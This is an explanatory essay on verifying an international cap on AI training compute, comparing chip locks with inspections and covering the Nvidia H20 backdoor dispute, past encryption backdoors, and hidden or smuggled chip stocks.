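Suppose the United States and China each have a million AI chips and have agreed that no training run may exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. If the agreement relies on inspections, nothing on the chips enforces the limit. Either country could start a forbidden run at any time and, at 40 percent of peak speed, complete it in 29 days. Aarne and Petrie call this unrestricted capacity a "compute overhang." If the agreement collapsed, both countries could immediately use the training methods they had agreed were too dangerous.

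Locks would prevent that sudden race, because neither country could start until it had defeated the lock or built new chips. But suppose China secretly finds a firmware flaw that lets it unlock all its chips, and it finishes its run in 29 days. Washington notices after two weeks, when its own chips are still locked. If American engineers need six months to unlock them, the United States finishes six and a half months behind China, compared with two weeks behind under inspection.

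In Aarne and Petrie's formula, the longer delay raises q, the first cheater's chance of winning. Inspection keeps q close to one half, because a country that detects a breach can use all its resources to respond. They conclude that an agreement based on verification would likely be more stable, provided verification alone addresses the risks that motivated the agreement.

Gan doesn't compare locks with inspections, but his model includes the time a country needs to restart, which a lock would lengthen for the honest side. At his baseline price for monitoring, the pause cannot hold even at the start if restarting takes more than about five months. That assumes the cheater can use all its chips. If it had to break the locks one by one and had unlocked only a tenth of its chips, Gan's equations imply that it would need about 18 months to catch up instead of 12. The limit on the honest side's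 restart time would then rise to about 11 months.

Locks that expire automatically, like the fixed-term binding commitments that Petrie and colleagues described, would shorten the honest side's delay. If both countries locked their chips for 30 days at a time, the victim of a breach would be free to use its chips again within 30 days. In Gan's example, a one-month delay brings the end of the pause forward from month 18.9 to month 14.8. In return, neither country could openly start a forbidden run with less than a month's notice, as long as both renewed their locks a month in advance.

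The danger of a sudden race may itself discourage cheating, so an agreement kept by inspection could be less likely to collapse because its collapse would be worse. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the limit on q would rise from 0.74 to 0.89 if the race raised the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 25 percent. This would help little if a government miscalculated, or if a small violation unraveled the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught in a minor breach could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust, though the discovery of one secret data center would make other states wonder how many more there were.

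### What would favor locks

Aarne and Petrie name one situation in which locks would be more stable than inspections, which is when a short burst of forbidden computing could do catastrophic damage or give a state a decisive advantage, so that detection would come too late to help. But if checks were nearly continuous, the state would have to finish the computing within hours, and Aarne and Petrie did not find that particularly plausible in April 2025.

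Slower checks give a cheater more time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), by Dean and Larsen, who also co-wrote Plan A, argues that basic audits of how AI companies use their chips would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown. It suggests that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even against companies trying hard to evade them. If that means a country with a million chips could use 6 percent of them for forbidden work unnoticed, those 60,000 chips would complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 16 months. A five-year pause would leave time for three such runs, not counting any on chips the country had never declared.

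Better audits would also help an agreement that uses locks. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development, other than switching the chips off, needs audited reports of how companies use their compute. Otherwise a company can do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

Locks would also work better than inspections if breaking the lock on one chip didn't make the next easier to break, and if the honest side could quickly unlock its own chips after a proven breach. No lock that could do this against a state exists yet.

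The tools for inspecting running chips are not ready either. In the December 2026 survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged that a treaty to pause training at that point would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Companies could then not use those chips to run the existing models that Plan A would keep available during the pause.

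## The H20 dispute and the fear of backdoors

Plan A would eventually let Washington and Beijing halt each other's AI chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator suggested that the American company Nvidia might already have built that ability into the H20, a slower relative of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within US export controls. The Trump administration had recently reversed an effective ban on selling the H20 in China.

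### The summons and the denial

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, and told it to explain the "backdoor security risks" of the H20 and hand over supporting documents. As its reasons, the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have mature tracking and location, and remote shutdown technologies" (translation by TRT World, 2025). It did not name the experts or offer technical evidence.

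Other translations make the second claim weaker. In Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* and in the English report by Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency, the experts say the technologies are mature, which could mean just that Nvidia knows how to build them. This weaker claim was plausible, since Petrie had argued in 2024 that a firmware update could add expiring licenses to chips like the H100 within a year.

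Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them," a spokesperson said in a statement published by Fortune (2025). Chinese authorities were meanwhile sending companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government or national security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

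Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors, so the notices do not show whether officials believed the allegation. Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales at stake and could not prove that a chip whose design it keeps secret had no backdoor.

### Tracking becomes American policy

The lawmakers the regulator had in mind were probably the sponsors of the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a press report that interpreted the original bill as leaving room for remote kill switches later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

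Within a year of becoming law, the revised bill would require every covered chip sent abroad to have a mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted it to a forbidden country. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic inspections. The blogger Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections have to come at random or at very short notice, because a smuggler who expects a visit can move things beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors use surprise visits for the same reason.

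The strictest option is a ping. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 800 kilometers each way, so the chip cannot be in mainland China, about 2,000 kilometers away. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delays. The chip does not have to accept any commands, so it could support this method without having a shutdown function.

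The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that "of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing or confirm it.

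By then Nvidia had its own tracking software. In December 2025 it presented the software as an optional service that customers install themselves, and said it could read data from a chip but not change how the chip works. According to Wccftech, the software could also indicate which country a chip was running in. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, mandatory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software lets them prove the identity and location of their chips to American export auditors, and it already covered more than 100,000 chips.

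The software had gone from optional to compulsory for these companies in a year. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the 2025 promises described Nvidia's policy at the time and did not bind the company afterward.

Three days later, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill, the last approval it needed from congressional negotiators. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported that this made passage much more likely, though Congress had not yet voted on the final bill. The administration had advised on the act and two related bills without endorsing them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The act would apply only to chips that leave the United States, whereas a treaty lock would also have to apply to chips that stay there.

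### Permission to buy, and permission to import

Washington meanwhile allowed sales of a better chip. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, which matches the H100 in raw speed but has more memory, to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the Commerce Department set these terms in January 2026:

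- officials review each export application separately, where they had previously presumed a refusal
- shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to US customers for domestic use
- Chinese buyers must screen their own customers
- an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips' performance and security
- the chips incur a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States on the way to China

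Testing the chips in an American laboratory may have reassured Washington that it was exporting only what it had approved, but a Chinese security official could see the same testing as another chance for someone to alter them.

The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, but Beijing restricted imports. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 chips, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips in Hong Kong could have completed a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about 48 days.

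On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a Georgetown University researcher's comment that China had already refused most deliveries. That week a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described US export controls as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction," according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. None of these sources attributes China's refusals to fear of backdoors specifically. But a government that turns away chips it badly needs, partly to avoid depending on an American supplier, would be unlikely to buy chips that stop working unless Washington approves.

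### Why a treaty lock looks like a hostile one

A chip lock that enforces a treaty can use the same circuits as a foreign government's kill switch, because both work by letting someone other than the owner decide what the chip may do.

| Feature | Use under a treaty | Use by a hostile designer |
|---|---|---|
| The chip signs statements about its identity and location | Shows that declared chips are where they should be | Maps a rival's data centers |
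| The chip stops without a valid license | Holds a state to an agreed limit | Cuts off computing in a crisis |
| Only the manufacturer can sign new firmware | Keeps the owner from deleting the rules | Lets the manufacturer add new ones |
| The chip destroys its keys when someone opens it | Stops the owner from breaking the lock | Stops the owner from looking for a backdoor |

Whether the features are benign depends on who holds the keys, who agreed to the rules and whether the other side's chips have the same lock. An engineer cannot determine any of this by inspecting the chip. The problem in the last row is the hardest to avoid, because the sealed enclosure that makes a treaty lock credible to rivals also prevents the owner from checking what is inside.

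A hidden lock could also be very small. Petrie's security block uses about 40,000 transistors, or one in every two million on an H100. A state that imports 100,000 chips can't inspect every transistor on every chip, and finding no lock in a sample would not prove that the rest had none.

### Three American precedents

The Chinese suspicion has some basis in history. The United States has had at least three public disputes over whether American encryption products gave US agencies secret or privileged access, with quite different outcomes.

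The first concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in the 1970s. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, had changed some of the cipher's number tables without explaining why, and cryptographers suspected a backdoor. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new method of attack, and the altered tables turned out to resist it unusually well. One of the cipher's designers at IBM later confirmed that this was deliberate. The suspicion about the tables was wrong, but the NSA had also favored a short key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key.

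The second concerned Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the US standards agency approved in 2006 and the NSA had helped to write. Encryption software uses random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. Dual_EC used two published constants whose origin its designers never properly explained. A miniature version shows why that mattered. Take 5 and 10 as the constants, keep only remainders after dividing by 23, and start with the secret state 7:

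1. The generator outputs 5⁷, which is 17.
2. It replaces its secret state with 10⁷, which is 14.
3. Next time it outputs 5¹⁴, which is 13.

An outsider sees only the 17. But 10 equals 5³ in this arithmetic, so raising 17 to the third power gives 14, the new secret state. Anyone who knows the 3 can predict the 13 and every later number. The real standard used points on an elliptic curve in place of 5 and 10. Nobody could feasibly work out the link between the points from the points themselves, but whoever chose them could have picked the link first.

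Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed in 2007 that such a link was possible. In 2013, documents that Edward Snowden leaked described an NSA effort to weaken commercial encryption, and the standards agency withdrew Dual_EC the next year. Many people suspect that the NSA kept the secret number, but nobody has published it or shown that the agency used it. Aarne and Petrie write only that people have "speculated" about deliberate weaknesses in Dual_EC and DES.

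In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that its firewalls contained unauthorized code. Researchers found that someone had replaced a constant in Juniper's version of Dual_EC. The change would have let anyone who knew the new constant's mathematical link to the algorithm's other constant decrypt customers' traffic. An intruder had apparently taken over an existing weakness.

The third case is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993 as a way to encrypt phone calls while openly giving access to police with legal authority. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that police could use to find the call's key, and a 16-bit checksum protected the block against forgery. In 1994 the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could keep the encryption but prevent police access by trying random blocks until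 the receiving chip accepted one. There were only 65,536 possible checksums, so the search took less than an hour. Few customers wanted the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

Splitting the key did not make Clipper acceptable abroad, because one government held both halves. In Aarne and Petrie's proposal, the approvers would instead be rival states. Blaze's forgery is also a warning about treaty locks, because a state trying to escape a limit unnoticed would look for that kind of shortcut.

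### Nvidia's case against any kill switch

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in control that can disable a chip is a single point of failure, which criminals or hostile states would try to take over. The post adds that good security relies on several independent safeguards, that the law expects companies to fix weaknesses, not add them, and that Nvidia's chips also run in medical scanners and air traffic radar. In Nvidia's view, features such as remote wiping on a phone are different because the owner chooses and controls them. The post cites Clipper as proof that official backdoors create weaknesses that adversaries can exploit, although the flaw Blaze found let users avoid government eavesdropping and did not let outsiders listen in.

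The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law extends the argument to tracking, saying that mandatory location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, replies that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. It adds that they would allow more exports, because officials who can find diverted chips have less reason to ban sales outright. This defense is convincing for location checks, which give an outsider information without control, but it does not extend to a shutdown function.

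Treaty lock designs partly address the concern about shutdown functions. Nvidia's post is mainly about secret controls that someone can trigger remotely without the owner's consent. A treaty lock would be public, and its owner would have agreed to it. A chip whose license expires stops without a remote command, so a hacker has no stop signal to forge. Splitting the signing key among several holders removes the most obvious single point of failure.

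Chips that check firmware signatures already depend on a secret that an intruder could steal, the manufacturer's signing key. But an owner can refuse new firmware and keep using the chip, whereas a chip with a license stops working unless it keeps receiving new signatures. Nvidia is right that this dependence is an additional weakness. How much it matters depends on what the chip is used for, and a treaty would not need to lock the chips in medical scanners.

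### Agreeing on a design

Most of the proposals for building trust come from Aarne and Petrie, who start with the design of the security parts. They warn against simply adopting existing commercial ones, because chipmakers rush to release products, buyers can't easily judge security, and the security features are often hard to separate from the rest of a proprietary chip. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, a security chip whose design anyone can inspect, are a better starting point. Engineers from rival states could review such a design together, or write a new one, and justify every choice to each other.

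This kind of review would probably have caught Dual_EC. A Chinese reviewer would have asked where the two constants came from, and the designers would have had to derive them by a public procedure that ruled out a hidden link between them. It might also have settled suspicions about DES years earlier, if the NSA had been willing to reveal what it knew about attacks.

Joint review works less well for the enclosure, because nobody can prove mathematically that a physical barrier has no weak spot. It also would not cover the AI chip, which was the subject of the Chinese complaint. Nvidia is very unlikely to publish the plans for its main product. If all data entering or leaving the AI chip has to pass through a trusted guarantee processor, the small chip that checks the rules, a hidden receiver in the AI chip would be much harder to reach from outside. This would not stop a hidden timer, which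 needs no outside message.

Rivals that cannot agree on one design could use a pair of security processors, one from each bloc, as a joint computing center would. The device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. The Chinese processor would keep the American one from secretly approving forbidden runs, but the American one could still be made to stop the chip by returning a wrong answer. The arrangement therefore would not prevent remote shutdown, one of the two functions that worried the Chinese regulator.

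A third processor from a neutral bloc and a majority vote would fix this, as long as the neutral supplier did not side with one of the others. Aarne and Petrie think redundancy is most practical with only two blocs. The two processors would also need the same random numbers, or their encrypted outputs would never match. The processors could combine a number from each side. If neither side saw the other's number before choosing its own, the result would be unpredictable even if one source had a backdoor like Dual_EC's.

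Each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. But the strongest enclosures ruin the chip when they detect tampering, so China would be installing thousands of American-made enclosures that can destroy the chips inside. Aarne and Petrie suggest denying the designing bloc access to the finished devices, which would block a remote trigger but not a timer. An enclosure that only erased its keys would be easier to accept, because after a false alarm the owner would lose its proof of compliance but not the chip.

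### Checking what the factory made

A sound design helps only if the factory builds it. Aarne and Petrie propose a resident representative from each bloc, cameras in every plant, and background checks for the staff. Manufacturing machines would produce only the approved design unless an international official authorized a change. A different organization would test each processor at a randomly chosen site.

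Random allocation would also stop anyone from steering altered devices to a chosen customer. If 1,000 of a million devices were altered, a buyer of 100,000 would get about 100 of them rather than as many as 1,000.

This might work for the small guarantee processor, which several countries could make. It would be much harder for the AI chip, because inspectors would need to see the most valuable manufacturing technology in the world. Congress is instead moving to restrict China's access to that technology. The Match Act, one of the two bills that accompany the Chip Security Act, would make allies tighten their limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China.

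The last check is to tear down finished devices at random. If inspectors test one device in 1,000, each altered device has a 99.9 percent chance of escaping. The chance that 1,000 altered devices all escape is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. Aarne and Petrie give the right figure, but a footnote mislabels the formula for it as the chance of catching none.

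| Altered devices | Chance of catching at least one by testing 1 in 1,000 | Share to test for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

Taking apart 1,000 devices out of a million would cost about $30 million at $30,000 each. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of ten altered devices, inspectors would have to destroy about 260,000, worth nearly $8 billion. Sampling is therefore a good defense against a kill switch meant to disable a large part of a rival's chips, but a poor one against a thief who needs a single weak device to steal a model.

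These odds assume that the laboratory recognizes every altered device it examines. If it notices only one in ten of them, the 63 percent falls to about 10 percent. Inspection would miss a flaw in the approved design itself, since every device would match the plans. For example, a laboratory that took apart a device running Dual_EC would have found exactly what the standard specified.

Beijing has so far mostly avoided the risk of an American backdoor by steering companies toward Chinese processors. Under a treaty, however, Washington would have to trust locks on chips that Huawei designed, and American inspectors would ask to see the factory.

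## Chips without locks: existing stock, hidden clusters and Huawei's production

A lock would restrict only the chips that carry it, even if Washington and Beijing agreed on the design and monitored every factory that built it. Companies have already bought millions of AI chips without locks. Smugglers have moved some of them to places no government has declared, and a state with its own chip industry can make more chips without locks.

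### Chips that companies already own

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures for the world's AI chips from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI put the total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, researchers convert each chip by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's number. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, and Huawei's newest Ascend as about half of one.

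Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to large companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to Chinese owners as a group. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies, some of them known, and to unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace the owners of all but around a million of the 4.5 million. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

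The bound is very rough. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the "other" category (*Changelog*, 2026). The mistake had inflated that category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about as much as the hidden stock that Koopmanschap and Barten were trying to estimate.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15 percent of the total. That figure dates from the launch of Epoch AI's data center database, which then covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts coverage at 46 percent as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary data centers that Epoch AI has not studied yet, because it concentrates on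 the largest sites and on the United States.

Few of these chips would be hard for a treaty body to find. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But none of the chips has a treaty lock, and they are very unevenly distributed. Since 2022, about 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including China's own chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A treaty that locked only new chips would therefore leave the United States with about seven times as much unlocked compute as China, which would give Beijing good reason to refuse it.

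Time helps less than it seems to. Suppose that the world's compute doubles every year and that every new chip carries a lock. The unlocked share falls to 50 percent after one year, 25 percent after two and 12.5 percent after three. In 2025 the stock actually tripled, by Epoch AI's estimate, and at that pace the unlocked share would be below 4 percent after three years. But the old chips would still do as much work as before. If a government gathered 200,000 of them, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, in 100 days they could deliver

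200,000 × 10¹⁵ × (100 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

at peak speed. At 40 percent of peak they would need 145 days to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run. Those 200,000 chips are 1 percent of the 20.2 million.

### What a satellite can see

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Together, these distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

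Koopmanschap and Barten describe how these signs fade as a site gets smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has an array of cooling towers, although its computers need only about 2,000 square meters of floor. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so the site stands out from above. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

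Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit of 10 megawatts mainly on one test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four sites below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one open study cannot show how small a site an intelligence agency could find.

Electricity records have the same weakness, because cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories draw power steadily day and night, as data centers do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which inspectors could conceivably check one by one. Above 0.1 megawatts the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of other businesses use about that much power.

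Large data centers can also escape discovery. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Epoch AI also relies heavily on building permits and company announcements, which a government would not publish for a secret project.

Outsiders can learn a lot about a data center that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, where construction began with an official ceremony, from the clearing of the land in October 2023. The analysts took blurred fan blades, and at one building parked cars, as signs that buildings had started operating. By August 2026 the site held an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and drew 170 megawatts for its computers. That is about 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent,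 roughly double what Koopmanschap and Barten assume for Nvidia's chips, so a secret cluster of Huawei chips would be easier to spot than a cluster of H100s with the same computing capacity.

### Chips that smugglers moved

Smuggling shows how many chips can evade a control that a powerful government is trying to enforce. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

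The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, they added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of that total, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. They allowed for false reports and chips that never arrived, then assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gave about 700,000. The final figure combines the two estimates.

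Other estimates are of similar size. A CNAS study put the number at about 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed some of the same assumptions about vendors. Customs records are more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

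Nvidia sold most of the smuggled chips, so the worldwide total probably already includes them, most likely under "other" owners. Expiring licenses would discourage future smuggling but would not affect the chips that smugglers have already delivered. A single project that collected all 660,000 could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 44 days at 40 percent of peak speed, but the chips seem to belong to many separate buyers, some of whom ordered only a few hundred.

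### What Huawei can make

Of all countries, China would be the most likely to need its own unlocked chips if it left an agreement, because it imports its best chips from its main rival. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC, the country's most advanced chip manufacturer, makes a growing share of the processors in them.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million expected from Nvidia. The main constraints on Huawei's production are the processor and its memory.

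US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half as many as the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects this gap to last through 2030.

Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes yields, the share of chips that work, but Huawei's latest design offers a clue. Its leading chip in 2025 used two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimeters each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. The 2026 version, which depends more on SMIC, uses two pieces of about 400 square millimeters each. Smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. At 0.3 fatal defects per square centimeter, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 14 percent of the larger pieces would work, compared with 30 percent of the smaller ones.

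Memory is the tighter constraint for now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips on top of one another. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Its estimate for that year's production breaks down as follows:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
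|---|---|
| Slower memory without stacking, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei intends the 750,000 chips with slower memory for an early stage of answering users' questions, so they are poorly suited to training. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations considers it virtually impossible for Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia. It also says that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

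These comparisons matter in a race between the two countries, but under an agreement capping training runs at, say, 10²⁷ FLOP, Huawei would need only enough chips to exceed the cap. At its estimated 2026 rate of about 73,000 H100-equivalents a month, with each chip joining the run on arrival at 40 percent of peak speed, it could finish a run of that size in about five months. With Chinese HBM alone, it would make about 10,000 a month and the run would take about 14 months. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, which would cut the time back to about five months. The memory shortage therefore lengthens the response window only for a few years.

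The real times would probably be longer. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. But Huawei's software is likely to improve, because the shortage of American chips gives Chinese developers a strong reason to help fix it.

### A limit that has to keep falling

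Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so governments that want to hold the danger constant have to keep lowering the cap.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds a year, which is in the range of published estimates for language models, a capability that took 10²⁷ FLOP would take 3.7 × 10²⁵ three years later. The 200,000 old chips that needed 145 days would then need about five. An unlocked chip therefore becomes more useful to a cheater as it ages, even though a company may be ready to throw it away.

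Domestic regulators, by contrast, face pressure to raise their compute thresholds. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU AI Act's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because ordinary training runs keep growing. That makes sense for a rule aimed at the largest models of the day, but a treaty meant to keep a certain capability out of everyone's reach could not do the same.

The lower the cap, the smaller the site that can break it. The times below assume that a site runs at 40 percent of peak speed:

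| H100s at the site | Power | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 289 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 8 years | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 79 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 790 years | 8 years | 289 days |

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵, and MIRI's draft treaty at 10²⁴. A satellite would have a good chance of finding any single site large enough to exceed the 10²⁷ limit within a few years, but a site that looks like a hotel from above could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in a month.

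Training methods that need less communication between chips also make it easier to split a run among several sites. A government could then divide 200,000 chips among 200 buildings of 1,000, each too small to stand out. However, it would need 200 sets of staff, leases and power contracts. If inspectors had a 2 percent chance of finding each building, independently of the others, they would have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding one would leave the other 199 running, but it would prove that the government was cheating.

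### Does detection fail first?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that hidden chips will defeat an agreement before anything else does. They divide enforcement into keeping known chips within the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding undeclared chips. If inspectors cannot tell what a known data center is doing, they can cut its power. If new chips escape the register, the members can stop production, because only a handful of factories make them. Both measures are drastic, but they work at any threshold. There is no such last resort for hidden chips, because inspectors cannot cut power to a data center they have not found.

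How much hidden chips matter depends on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searchers to find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately conceals them. If someone does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though hiding 100,000 would be hard. Hidden sites of that size may be tolerable for years under a high cap. Still, two of the eight proposals include no method of searching for hidden chips.

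They may be too confident about new chips. They count only three makers of HBM, none of them Chinese, but Epoch AI's production model already includes two Chinese companies, CXMT and XMC, supplying HBM to Huawei. Ansari warns that chip production will be concentrated enough for hardware controls only for a limited time, and that developing the controls could take about as long. The new Chinese plants are large and well known, so inspectors could monitor them if Beijing allowed it.

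Koopmanschap and Barten leave political obstacles out of their analysis. Verification could fail long before anyone needed to look for a hidden data center, because a government might refuse to let inspectors into a declared one.

Most of the remedies try to reduce the number of chips that searchers would have to find. The obvious start is a register, which seven of the eight proposals include. Officials would compare members' declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Outside estimates are much too coarse for this. Most figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are accurate only to within a factor of about 1.5, while a 1 percent error in the worldwide count would be enough to miss the 200,000 chips in the example. The register would need serial numbers from Nvidia, Huawei and the other makers, and buyers' records of every resale.

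Governments could also buy unlocked chips or exchange them for locked ones. The servers in the largest alleged smuggling case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, so a million H100-equivalents would cost around $18 billion, or perhaps twice that on the Chinese gray market. The offer would attract small companies and resellers who hold chips as an investment. A government running a secret project would not sell, but it would have fewer places to buy chips without attracting attention.

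If owners keep their old chips at declared sites, inspectors can measure power use and network traffic from outside the chips, even if the chips never get locks. Ansari reports that software using these measurements has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centers. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work, and it is less accurate when a training run is spread over several providers. Power measurements alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

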